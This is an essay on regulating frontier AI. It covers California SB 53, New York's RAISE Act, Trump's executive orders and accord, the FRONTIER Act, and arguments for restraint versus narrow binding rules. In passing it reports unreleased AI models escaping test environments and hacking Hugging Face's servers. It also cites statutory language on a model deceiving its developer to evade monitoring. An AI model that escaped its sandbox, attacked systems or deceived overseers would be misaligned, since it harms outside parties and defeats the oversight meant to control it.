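# Can Government Regulation of Frontier AI Be Judicious? Preventing Harm Without Destroying Economic Value

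## The question and the law as it stands

Frontier AI commonly means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, using very large amounts of computing power. Legislators in the United States and Europe have begun to decide what those companies must do before and after they release a model.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the frontier AI company Anthropic, argued that companies' own precautions will not be enough and that governments will also have to act to some extent. He was uneasy about this for three reasons. Government action can destroy economic value. It can also coerce people who doubt the danger, and he granted that they may be right. Finally, regulation commonly backfires, especially when the technology changes quickly, and can worsen the problem it was meant to solve.

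He wrote that regulation should therefore be judicious, and he gave three tests: a rule should avoid collateral damage, be as simple as possible, and impose the least burden that gets the job done. Collateral damage would include the costs to a university laboratory that has to hire a compliance lawyer for a model that nobody considers dangerous. Simplicity matters because developers have to know in advance what the law requires. A rule fails the third test if it is more burdensome than necessary or too weak to do the job.

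Amodei thought there was a decent chance that much stronger action would become necessary, but he wanted it to wait for stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than existed in January 2026, and for enough detail about the danger to write rules against it. Until then he recommended limited rules. That advice is in tension with his forecast, in the same essay, that AI more capable than Nobel laureates in most fields could be one or two years away, or considerably further. If the near date is right, the evidence may arrive with little time left to legislate. He also has a stake in the answer, because Anthropic's main business is selling frontier models, which it could continue under modest duties but not under a halt.

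### Which models, which companies

A statute needs a more precise definition of a frontier model than "most capable". California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines one as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations (single steps of arithmetic). The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

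Amodei's tests conflict here. A count of operations is simple, and a developer can work it out before training starts. The revenue threshold spares small firms. But neither number measures danger, and the California legislature acknowledged in the statute that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day also pose catastrophic risks. It told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider how easily a developer can tell whether the law covers it and whether outsiders can verify this.

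In the United States, the companies at issue are mainly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Nvidia, which makes the chips, often takes part in the same discussions.

### The instruments, from lightest to heaviest

- *Voluntary pledge*: companies promise precautions, and no authority can punish them for breaking the promise.
- *Transparency rule*: developers must publish their safety procedures and test results and report incidents, but the state cannot stop a release.
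- *Third-party audit*: a qualified body independent of the developer examines the company or the model.
- *Licensing*: a developer needs government permission before it trains or releases a model.
- *Recall*: a government orders a released model out of use, as happened to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.
- *Halt*: frontier development stops, for a set time, until developers meet certain conditions, or for good.

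The order is approximate because a licence requirement applies to every model before anyone depends on it, while a recall affects a single model that customers may already rely on in their work. Licensing is also common in other hazardous industries. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, pointed out that drug companies do not approve their own drugs, that Boeing cannot certify its own aircraft, and that OpenAI and Anthropic need more government approvals for a new data centre than for the models they will build with it. The comparison does not establish whether any regulator could test a frontier model as reliably as an aircraft.

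### The states: duties to publish and report

Binding American law on frontier AI comes from the states, and so far it is near the light end of that range. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 in 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country.

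SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it does if so. The developer chooses most of the framework's content but must then legally follow it. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, by default every three months, of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models. The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from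 control.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if it puts lives at imminent risk. The definition is narrow, and most of its categories require death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers, injured nobody and did less than a billion dollars of damage, the break-in would count only if the agent had also deceived its own developer to get around monitoring. The deception would have to happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

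SB 53 imposes little burden by Amodei's tests. The legislature noted that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, so the law mainly requires them to continue and brings laggards up to the same standard. It therefore probably changes the leading companies' conduct only a little.

New York's law began stricter than California's and ended close to it. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act at first included a duty to hire outside auditors, but legislators removed it before the final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that a March 2026 amendment then adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut maximum penalties by 90 per cent, to $1 million for a first violation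 and $3 million for each later one. California's own cap is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company above the threshold. New York went further than California in one respect. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services with power to make rules. The office, which large developers will fund, can therefore add to the law's duties without a new statute.

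Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, and the European Commission has had powers to enforce those provisions since August 2026.

### Washington: orders and an accord

The federal government has put more effort into restraining the states than into regulating developers. On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress would have to pass a federal law that displaces state laws on the same matter, which is called preemption.

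Trump's order of 2 June 2026 was the first of his AI orders to give the government a part in assessing what advanced models can do, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) observed. Under the official text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency, the main American signals intelligence service, uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. It may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and help to choose those partners. Every step is voluntary for the developer, and a separate clause bars reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing. The tests cover only cyber capabilities,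 so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon falls outside them unless it is also good at hacking.

An earlier draft, from May, allowed up to 90 days of access. Some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. Trump called off the signing ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The White House finished the testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared, so outsiders could hardly judge whether the framework was simple or effective.

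Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. (The administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. In most other writing, and in the bills to ban it, superintelligence means AI that exceeds human abilities.) The one-page text describes four layers of protection: internal controls on models in training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and oversight by the company's board. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported it as a voluntary agreement. Its wording is weaker than the list suggests, since the companies state that they "believe" each of them "should" put the layers in place. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*,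 a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies for the US government found the word "will" only in a promise to meet regularly and set standards.

Trump called the accord morally binding. Sanger compared it with the pledges that President Joe Biden obtained from many of the same firms in 2023, and found one improvement: a commitment to place outside experts inside the development process who can raise the alarm. He doubted that pledges would be enough after a summer in which AI agents had escaped their test environments and hacked into other companies. A pledge imposes almost no burden, but whether it works depends on companies that compete with one another and face no legal penalty for falling short.

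### Congress after the midterms

Congress has passed no general law on frontier models. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists more than a dozen bills and frameworks. They range from the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that provides for audits, incident reports and an emergency power, to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar.

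| Measure | Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Transparency rule | In force since 1 January 2026 | Goodwin |
| New York RAISE Act | Transparency rule with a supervising office | Final text of 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* |
| Illinois SB 315 | State measure | Part of the state patchwork that no federal law has displaced | |
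| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Binding duties under the European Commission | Enforcement powers since August 2026 | |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary testing before release | In effect since 2 June 2026 | Federal Register |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | In place since 29 September 2026 | Mascellino |
| FRONTIER Act | Transparency, audit and emergency orders | Before Congress since June 2026 | Crowell & Moring |
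| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban, and a pause until a federal agency exists | Before Congress since September 2026 | Crowell & Moring |

The elections of 3 November changed who decides on these bills. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They also took six governorships from the Republicans, which gives them 30. States may well act before Congress does.

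From January 2027 Democrats will control congressional committees, hearings and subpoenas, but passing laws will be harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, four more than the Democrats will have. Trump can veto what passes, and an override takes two thirds of each chamber. If every member votes and no Democrat defects, that requires eleven Republican senators and about thirty Republican representatives. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) therefore expects investigations first, and possibly no major statute before the 2028 elections. It also says preemption by Congress is far less likely than before, because Democrats mostly want federal rules to be a minimum that states can build on. Lawmakers had still not settled the question of preemption in early December, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s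 worst harms* (2026).

It is unclear how far voters asked for any of this. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* gives the split as 65 per cent of Democrats and 39 per cent of Republicans. But the question combined AI with data centres, and a voter angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills may have no view on model testing. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI had not decided most people's votes, though he thought the election result made strong legislation much more likely. In a September AP-NORC poll that asked a more direct question, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, but that does not show which policy they would support.

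The new Congress has three competing positions to consider. Advocates of restraint, led by the Trump administration, argue that existing law and the companies' own precautions are enough for now, and that new duties would hobble an industry vital to the economy and to competition with other countries. Supporters of narrow binding rules, including Amodei, want limited duties on the largest developers now and stronger ones only if evidence later justifies them. Those who would slow or halt development, such as Sanders and the campaign group Irreplaceable, argue that companies should not keep building systems that many experts say nobody can control, and that a pause would give legislators time to write good law.

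## The case for restraint

Advocates of restraint want companies to develop and release AI freely and governments to correct harms as they appear. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, calls this "permissionless innovation", meaning that inventors should not need approval before they create something. In the institute's *Weekend Interview*, he contrasted it with the precautionary principle, which he described as a "mother, may I" approach to policy.

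According to R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, Thierer would let experiments proceed unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and would use targeted laws against specific abuses. Amodei would require evidence of imminent and concrete danger before much stronger action, a condition worded almost identically. The two differ mainly over what governments should do before there is such evidence.

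The Trump administration also favours restraint, largely because it wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones. Its AI Action Plan, as the R Street Institute quotes it, calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". In September 2026 Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity as a hoax, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The June recall of Claude Fable 5 departed from the administration's policy of restraint, and R Street, normally an ally on this subject, condemned it.

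### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, reach a similar position without Thierer's general suspicion of government. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will probably spread through society as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Before a new capability changes the economy much, companies have to build products around it, reorganise work and deal with existing regulation. In slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan wrote that the transformative effects will come "over decades".

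They argue that slow adoption also helps safety, because organisations test a system on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones. In their example, a robot is told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it more responsibility. They treat deception by AI systems as an important engineering problem that developers can work on, partly with the help of AI.

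Misuse needs a separate argument, because criminals can use AI without waiting for a company to reorganise. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 follow-up from the Knight Institute. They argue for resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. When internet worms began causing billions of dollars in damage, software companies paid people to report flaws, tested their code automatically and improved how they issued fixes, and governments did not restrict access to computers. Tools that find vulnerabilities far faster than any human were freely available for years, and defenders adopted them. To protect against biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend closer screening of orders for synthetic biological material and better tracking of dangerous substances, which would help whether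 or not the attacker had used AI.

They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI. Governments could do this by requiring licences to build models or by banning open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Nuclear nonproliferation was partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck and that rivals can match a frontier model within months. If governments rely on keeping models scarce, one leak or one cheaper training method could defeat the policy. With few models on the market, many users would also share the same weaknesses, much as a single worm could attack huge numbers of Windows computers in the 2000s.

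Critics dispute the analogy with earlier technologies. The essay *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI normal. The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom Kapoor and Narayanan were replying in May, argued that AI develops abilities its makers did not expect, so the history of other inventions is a poor guide. Critics gained a better example two months later, when unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The intrusion was far from a catastrophe, but it happened before customers had decided whether to trust the models, which is the stage at which Narayanan and Kapoor expect cautious organisations to catch a misbehaving system.

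Resilience also requires a lot from governments, which would have to pass laws, fund defences for schools, hospitals and power grids, build warning systems and coordinate many agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American federal government is not known for doing this well and that its efforts so far have been underwhelming. This weakens the case for restraint considerably, because a government could leave developers alone, which costs less, without paying for the defences they also recommend.

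### What regulators cannot know

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) that no central authority can gather the knowledge needed to run an economy. That knowledge is scattered among millions of people, and much of it concerns local circumstances. Market prices allow each person to respond to what the others know without anyone collecting it all.

An official deciding whether an AI capability does more good than harm faces a version of this problem. Hospitals, programmers and swindlers will use the same model in ways that no agency can list in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor give examples of how rules go wrong as a result. A law may classify all AI in insurance as high-risk, although deciding a claim and reading a scanned form carry very different risks. A law may also make a model's developer responsible for harms in settings they could not have foreseen.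 Frazier's *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (2026) criticised proposals in Utah and Washington that would make companion chatbots remind users, in some cases every hour, that they are using an AI tool. Users may learn to ignore such notices, including the important ones.

Hayek's argument has less force against rules on catastrophic risk. Prices reflect costs that buyers and sellers bear, but if a model helps someone attack a water supply, the harm falls on people who had no part in building, selling or buying the model. Economists call this an externality. Knowledge of what an unreleased model can do is also unusually concentrated in a few companies, which have no clear business reason to share all of it. A transparency rule would make some of that knowledge public without requiring an official to judge every use of a model.

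Hayek himself accepted some safety regulation, writing in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that a government could ban certain poisonous substances, or require precautions in their use, without undermining competition. His argument therefore counts most against detailed rules for particular applications and least against a duty to publish test results. Licensing falls somewhere between, depending on whether the official only checks for a specified danger or must also weigh a model's benefits.

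### Early rules and late rules

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. Early in a technology's life, governments can change its course easily but cannot foresee its effects. Once the effects are plain, people and businesses have come to depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

The American government regulated encryption early because officials feared that criminals would use it to hide their messages. It restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself a way to read private communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and later administrations reversed most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan use the episode as a warning against regulating AI out of fear.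 It also shows that governments can undo a premature rule, though not before it has harmed the people it restricted.

The other half of the dilemma counts against waiting. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI under uncertainty, observes that delay has its own risks, even though not knowing where the technology is heading makes it tempting. Correcting harms as they appear works best when the early harms are small, visible and reversible. Internet worms were costly, but engineers could study each one and repair the flaw, an opportunity that an engineered epidemic might not offer.

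Some measures avoid much of the dilemma. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend "no regret" policies, which would be useful whether AI turns out to be ordinary or extremely dangerous. These policies include early-warning systems, reports of harmful incidents and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers. Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, would write expiry dates into statutes and require governments to collect data on whether the rules work. Expiry dates make mistaken rules easier to remove, but a deadlocked Congress could let useful ones lapse.

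### The laws already in force

According to *Radical Optionality*, Thierer wants governments to enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. Fraud committed with a chatbot is still a crime, people injured by a company's carelessness can sue for negligence, and breaking into a computer is illegal whatever software the intruder uses. For standards beyond the law, the R Street Institute (2023) pointed to professional bodies and other non-governmental groups, which have developed ethical standards for algorithms and drawn attention to their risks.

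This approach needs no new agency and no legal definition of a frontier model. It also punishes the person who did the harm. Kapoor and Narayanan think this matters because restrictions on releases burden the toolmaker and all legitimate users.

But these laws mostly apply after someone has been hurt. A victim who sues has to prove what caused the injury, which may be hard when a model, a company that adapted it and a user all contributed. Damages cannot deter a company from risking losses far larger than everything it owns. Laws against hacking usually depend on a person's intent, and it may be unclear whose intent counts when an AI agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to attack. Fraud and negligence law also doesn't generally require a developer to disclose its safety test results to outsiders before a release. California's SB 53 requires some of this disclosure but leaves the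 other gaps largely unchanged.

### Regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries commonly obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few companies with a great deal at stake will organise and lobby, while the public usually will not, because each rule costs each person only a little. The essay *AI Regulation is Unsafe* applies this reasoning to AI and predicts that governments will pass a few reasonable rules along with many costly ones that protect small, well-organised groups.

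Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, made the charge against Amodei in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). Amodei had called in June 2026 for the federal government to have the power to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Miller replied that only rich companies could afford the tests and that a start-up with ten employees could not staff a complicated compliance programme. He also thought that limits on open-weight models would push smaller firms out of the market and leave their customers dependent on companies such as Anthropic.

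Defenders of the California and New York laws, including Amodei, answer that the $500 million revenue threshold spares small companies. Frazier notes that startups dispute how much it protects them, and he recommends judging a law by what companies experience. An exempt firm could still face costs if a large developer's contracts pass its obligations on to businesses that build on its models. Even so, a company with ten employees is very unlikely to train a model above California's computing threshold, and one that can afford the training can probably afford to test the model. Miller's objection is stronger for open-weight models, because a ban on releasing them would affect every small firm that uses them, regardless of the revenue threshold.

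Industry influence can also weaken rules, as it reportedly did with Trump's order on testing. Stigler's theory gives equal reason to distrust a company whether it asks for regulation or for none.

### The September dispute over a slowdown

The accusation became more concrete on 12 September 2026, when Amodei called on the whole industry to coordinate in slowing progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (also called xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

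Smaller developers objected that a slowdown would protect the leaders. David Bellamy, a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which the United Arab Emirates backs, estimated that the institute's model was about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He said in WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market under an industry-wide freeze. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, similarly objected to a "privately coordinated slowdown", since the largest laboratories already have the most computing power, money and customers. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that locked-out rivals could only sell themselves to an incumbent or close.

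Bellamy and Frosst work for competitors of the companies they criticise, so they have a stake too. Whether a slowdown would preserve the leaders' advantage also depends on its design. If every developer stopped at once, Bellamy's institute would remain six months behind, but if a rule stopped only work beyond today's best models, the institute could catch up and the leaders would lose part of their advantage. Frosst's point about money and customers would still apply.

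Trump offered a different objection, asking why the companies' leaders would want regulation that, strongly implemented, would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). This fits badly with the charge of capture, since rules that bankrupted Anthropic could hardly protect its market position.

On 18 September, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the products' makers in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers across the country. They argue that when competitors agree to improve their products more slowly, customers get less for their money, just as they do when competitors agree on prices. As evidence of an agreement, they cite the public statements of 12 September and a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described intense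 pressure not to slow down alone.

Amodei had foreseen the legal problem. He wanted the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to grant a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, ruled out any exemption for such powerful companies because they could use it to collude.

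The plaintiffs will probably have to prove that the executives did more than endorse one another's opinions, and that subscribers lost something as a result. A recent case suggests this may be hard. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed consumers' claims that Google's agreements on default search engines had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that they would otherwise have had better search options. The AI case is still at an early stage. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the judge in that case refused on 16 November to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the other defendants.

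The suit supports restraint less than it might appear to. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking Congress for regulation or seeking an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer said that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between the companies controlled safety. He was objecting to competitors making such agreements without public supervision, and legislation would answer that objection.

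### The rules that advocates of restraint accept

| Advocate | Accepts | Opposes or doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Transparency rules, audits, incident reports, whistleblower protection, legal protection for safety researchers | Licensing and bans on open-weight models |
| Thierer | A national framework from Congress, existing law, targeted laws against specific abuses | Broad state laws and approval before release |
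| Frazier | Intervention against proven risks at the frontier, with expiry dates and data collection | Untested duties on ordinary AI |
| Trump administration | A minimally burdensome national standard, voluntary testing | Mandatory licensing and state laws that impede the standard |

In testimony to a House subcommittee, Thierer urged Congress to act promptly on a national framework and warned against the "Europeanization" of American technology policy. He wanted Congress to act partly because the states were already acting, and a federal law that displaced state laws could reduce the total amount of regulation.

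Under Kapoor and Narayanan's more general test, an intervention is extraordinary to the extent that it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedure. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. SB 53 does fairly well by this test. It is precautionary and burdens developers, but a legislature passed it and it does not let the state stop a release. A presidential order to withdraw a model would need a much stronger justification.

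A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, notes that their scepticism about catastrophe leaves room for laws on present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation. They also advise governments to promote open models cautiously and to prepare to change course if AI does not develop as they expect.

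## The case for narrow binding rules

Supporters of narrow binding rules would leave most decisions about AI to companies and their customers. They want governments to step in where competition gives developers too little reason to be careful, and to bind only the few companies whose models could cause a catastrophe.

### Why markets may supply too little safety

A developer pays the full cost of extra safety testing, but much of the benefit goes to other people. This externality weakens Hayek's argument against rules on catastrophic risk. Suppose another month of testing costs the company $100 million and prevents $300 million of expected damage, of which the company would have had to pay $50 million. The benefit to society is three times the cost, but the company loses $50 million by testing. Lawsuits would correct this incentive only if courts made developers pay for all the damage they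 cause.

Customers cannot easily correct this, because they cannot see how safe a model is. In "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970), the economist George Akerlof described used-car buyers who cannot tell sound cars from defective ones. They offer a price based on average quality, and owners of sound cars, who would lose money at that price, stop selling. A business choosing between two AI models can compare their prices and try them on its own work, but it has no practical way to find out whether either would help a terrorist or deceive its operators. A developer that spends more on preventing such behavior will therefore struggle to charge more for its model.

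Specialists have trouble too. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which campaigns for mandatory audits, told AP that models become harder to oversee as they grow more powerful. An audit can give buyers information they lack, but it will change their choices only if they care about the result. A bank will pay for a model that does not leak its data, but it has much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger poison a reservoir. Better information alone would therefore not be enough to prevent harm to outsiders.

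### The race between developers

Competition can make careful companies behave like careless ones. To take an example with invented figures, suppose companies A and B share a market that yields $10 billion a year in profit, split equally if they take equal care. If only one cuts its testing, it releases sooner and takes $8 billion, leaving $2 billion for the other. Each company that cuts testing also causes expected accident losses of $1 billion a year for itself, $1 billion for its rival (because customers lose trust in the whole industry) and $6 billion for the public.

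| | B tests carefully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests carefully** | A 5, B 5, public 0 | A 1, B 7, public −6 |
| **A cuts testing** | A 7, B 1, public −6 | A 3, B 3, public −12 |

If B tests carefully, A earns 7 by cutting its testing and 5 by testing carefully too. If B cuts, A earns 3 by cutting and 1 by testing. A therefore earns 2 more by cutting, whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both cut and each earns 3 instead of the 5 it would have earned if both had tested carefully. The public loses 12.

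A voluntary pledge to test carefully doesn't change these payoffs. A company that trusts its rival to keep the pledge still gains 2 by breaking it. Now suppose a law imposes a penalty of 3 on any company that cuts testing. If its rival tests carefully, a company earns 5 by testing and 4 by cutting. If its rival cuts testing, the company earns 1 by testing and 0 by cutting. Both companies therefore test and earn 5, and neither pays the penalty.

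To deter a violation, the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught has to exceed the gain. If inspectors catch one violation in ten, a gain of $2 billion requires a fine above $20 billion. California's cap of $1 million per violation would barely change the payoffs in the table. Audits and incident reports matter partly because they raise the chance of detection, so a smaller fine is enough.

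The rule also has to cover both companies. If it binds only A, A earns 1 while B earns 7, and the public still loses 6. American legislation could cover a foreign developer that sells in the United States, but not a Chinese laboratory that sells only in China.

Real companies are somewhat less trapped than A and B. They compete year after year, so if they can observe one another's precautions, each may keep its pledge so that the others keep theirs. A developer may also fear that one serious accident would ruin it, in which case it no longer gains by taking less care. But the July statement by senior employees of several laboratories is some evidence that the pressure shown in the table is real.

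A transparency rule should ease the race to build powerful AI if it reveals developers' precautions, but might intensify the race if it reveals who is ahead. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, and found that the danger could rise when the teams knew more about one another's capabilities.

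The table also shows that a company has a selfish reason to ask for regulation, because it earns 5 under an enforced rule and 3 in the race. Reuters reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September 2026. Less than two months earlier, the company had found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. The call fits the race argument, but it also fits the theory of regulatory capture, and a single national law would spare OpenAI from following several state laws.

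### From transparency to testing

Until 2026 Amodei asked governments mainly for transparency. Anthropic supported SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois, and called for a similar federal standard. Amodei explained why in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). In 2023 and 2024 he could foresee that models might help people make biological weapons or might act against their operators, but not what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A detailed law would probably have created pointless work and missed the main risks. Published test results and incident reports would help legislators write a better law later.

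By June he thought the time had come. His main evidence was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which he thought had shown that frontier models could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure through hacking. He compared such models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and proposed a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) for certifying American aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a threshold of computing power. The government could then block or reverse a release if the model posed unacceptable risks.

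The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research and development that could accelerate the other three. By Amodei's account, only the risk of cyberattacks had clearly arrived. He wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind". He would therefore let governments stop a release over some dangers he expected but had not yet seen. He defends this by arguing that Congress can take several years to act, by which time AI may have changed completely.

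He still considers this proposal moderate, and he thinks much stronger measures should wait until AI resembles nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon. But a power to block releases is close to licensing, and Kapoor and Narayanan would probably call it extraordinary because it restricts a company before anyone has demonstrated harm from the model.

A government might also be tempted to use this power to delay the products of a company that had criticised it. Amodei would limit the power to the four risks, tie its use to the third party's assessment, and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He did not say in the essay what those protections would be. The link to an outside assessment is probably the most useful limit, since an official who wanted to punish a company would first need an independent tester to find something wrong with its model.

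Amodei also admitted in a footnote that Anthropic had repeatedly run into trouble when it wrote fixed requirements for future models into its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety rules. Requirements that hardly matter can take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort, he said, while some of the biggest risks are left out. The figure seems to be a rough illustration, but the problem is serious. Anthropic knew its models better than any regulator could, and it still chose the wrong requirements. It could revise its policy afterwards, but Congress would find it much harder to amend a statute.

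This is a reason to specify the dangers in law and leave the choice of tests to people who can change them quickly. It is also a reason to doubt estimates, including Anthropic's, of how much a rule will improve safety.

### The FRONTIER Act

The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), leaves the tests to others in roughly this way. Its sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a 269-page draft on AI on 4 June 2026 and then split it into 11 bills, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The FRONTIER Act, which contains the rules on catastrophic risk, followed on 23 July.

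The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's threshold of 10^26 computing operations to define a frontier model. It sorts developers into tiers by size, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Size over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents |
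| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on developing AI | Publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly outside audit, register, and send regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on developing AI | Hire a government-licensed verifier to assess its precautions continuously |

Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, said the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models and spares startups, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The spending test supports his claim, and it also covers well-funded laboratories whose revenue falls short of California's $500 million threshold. But a laboratory that spent billions and sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest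 tier, even if it were building the country's most dangerous model.

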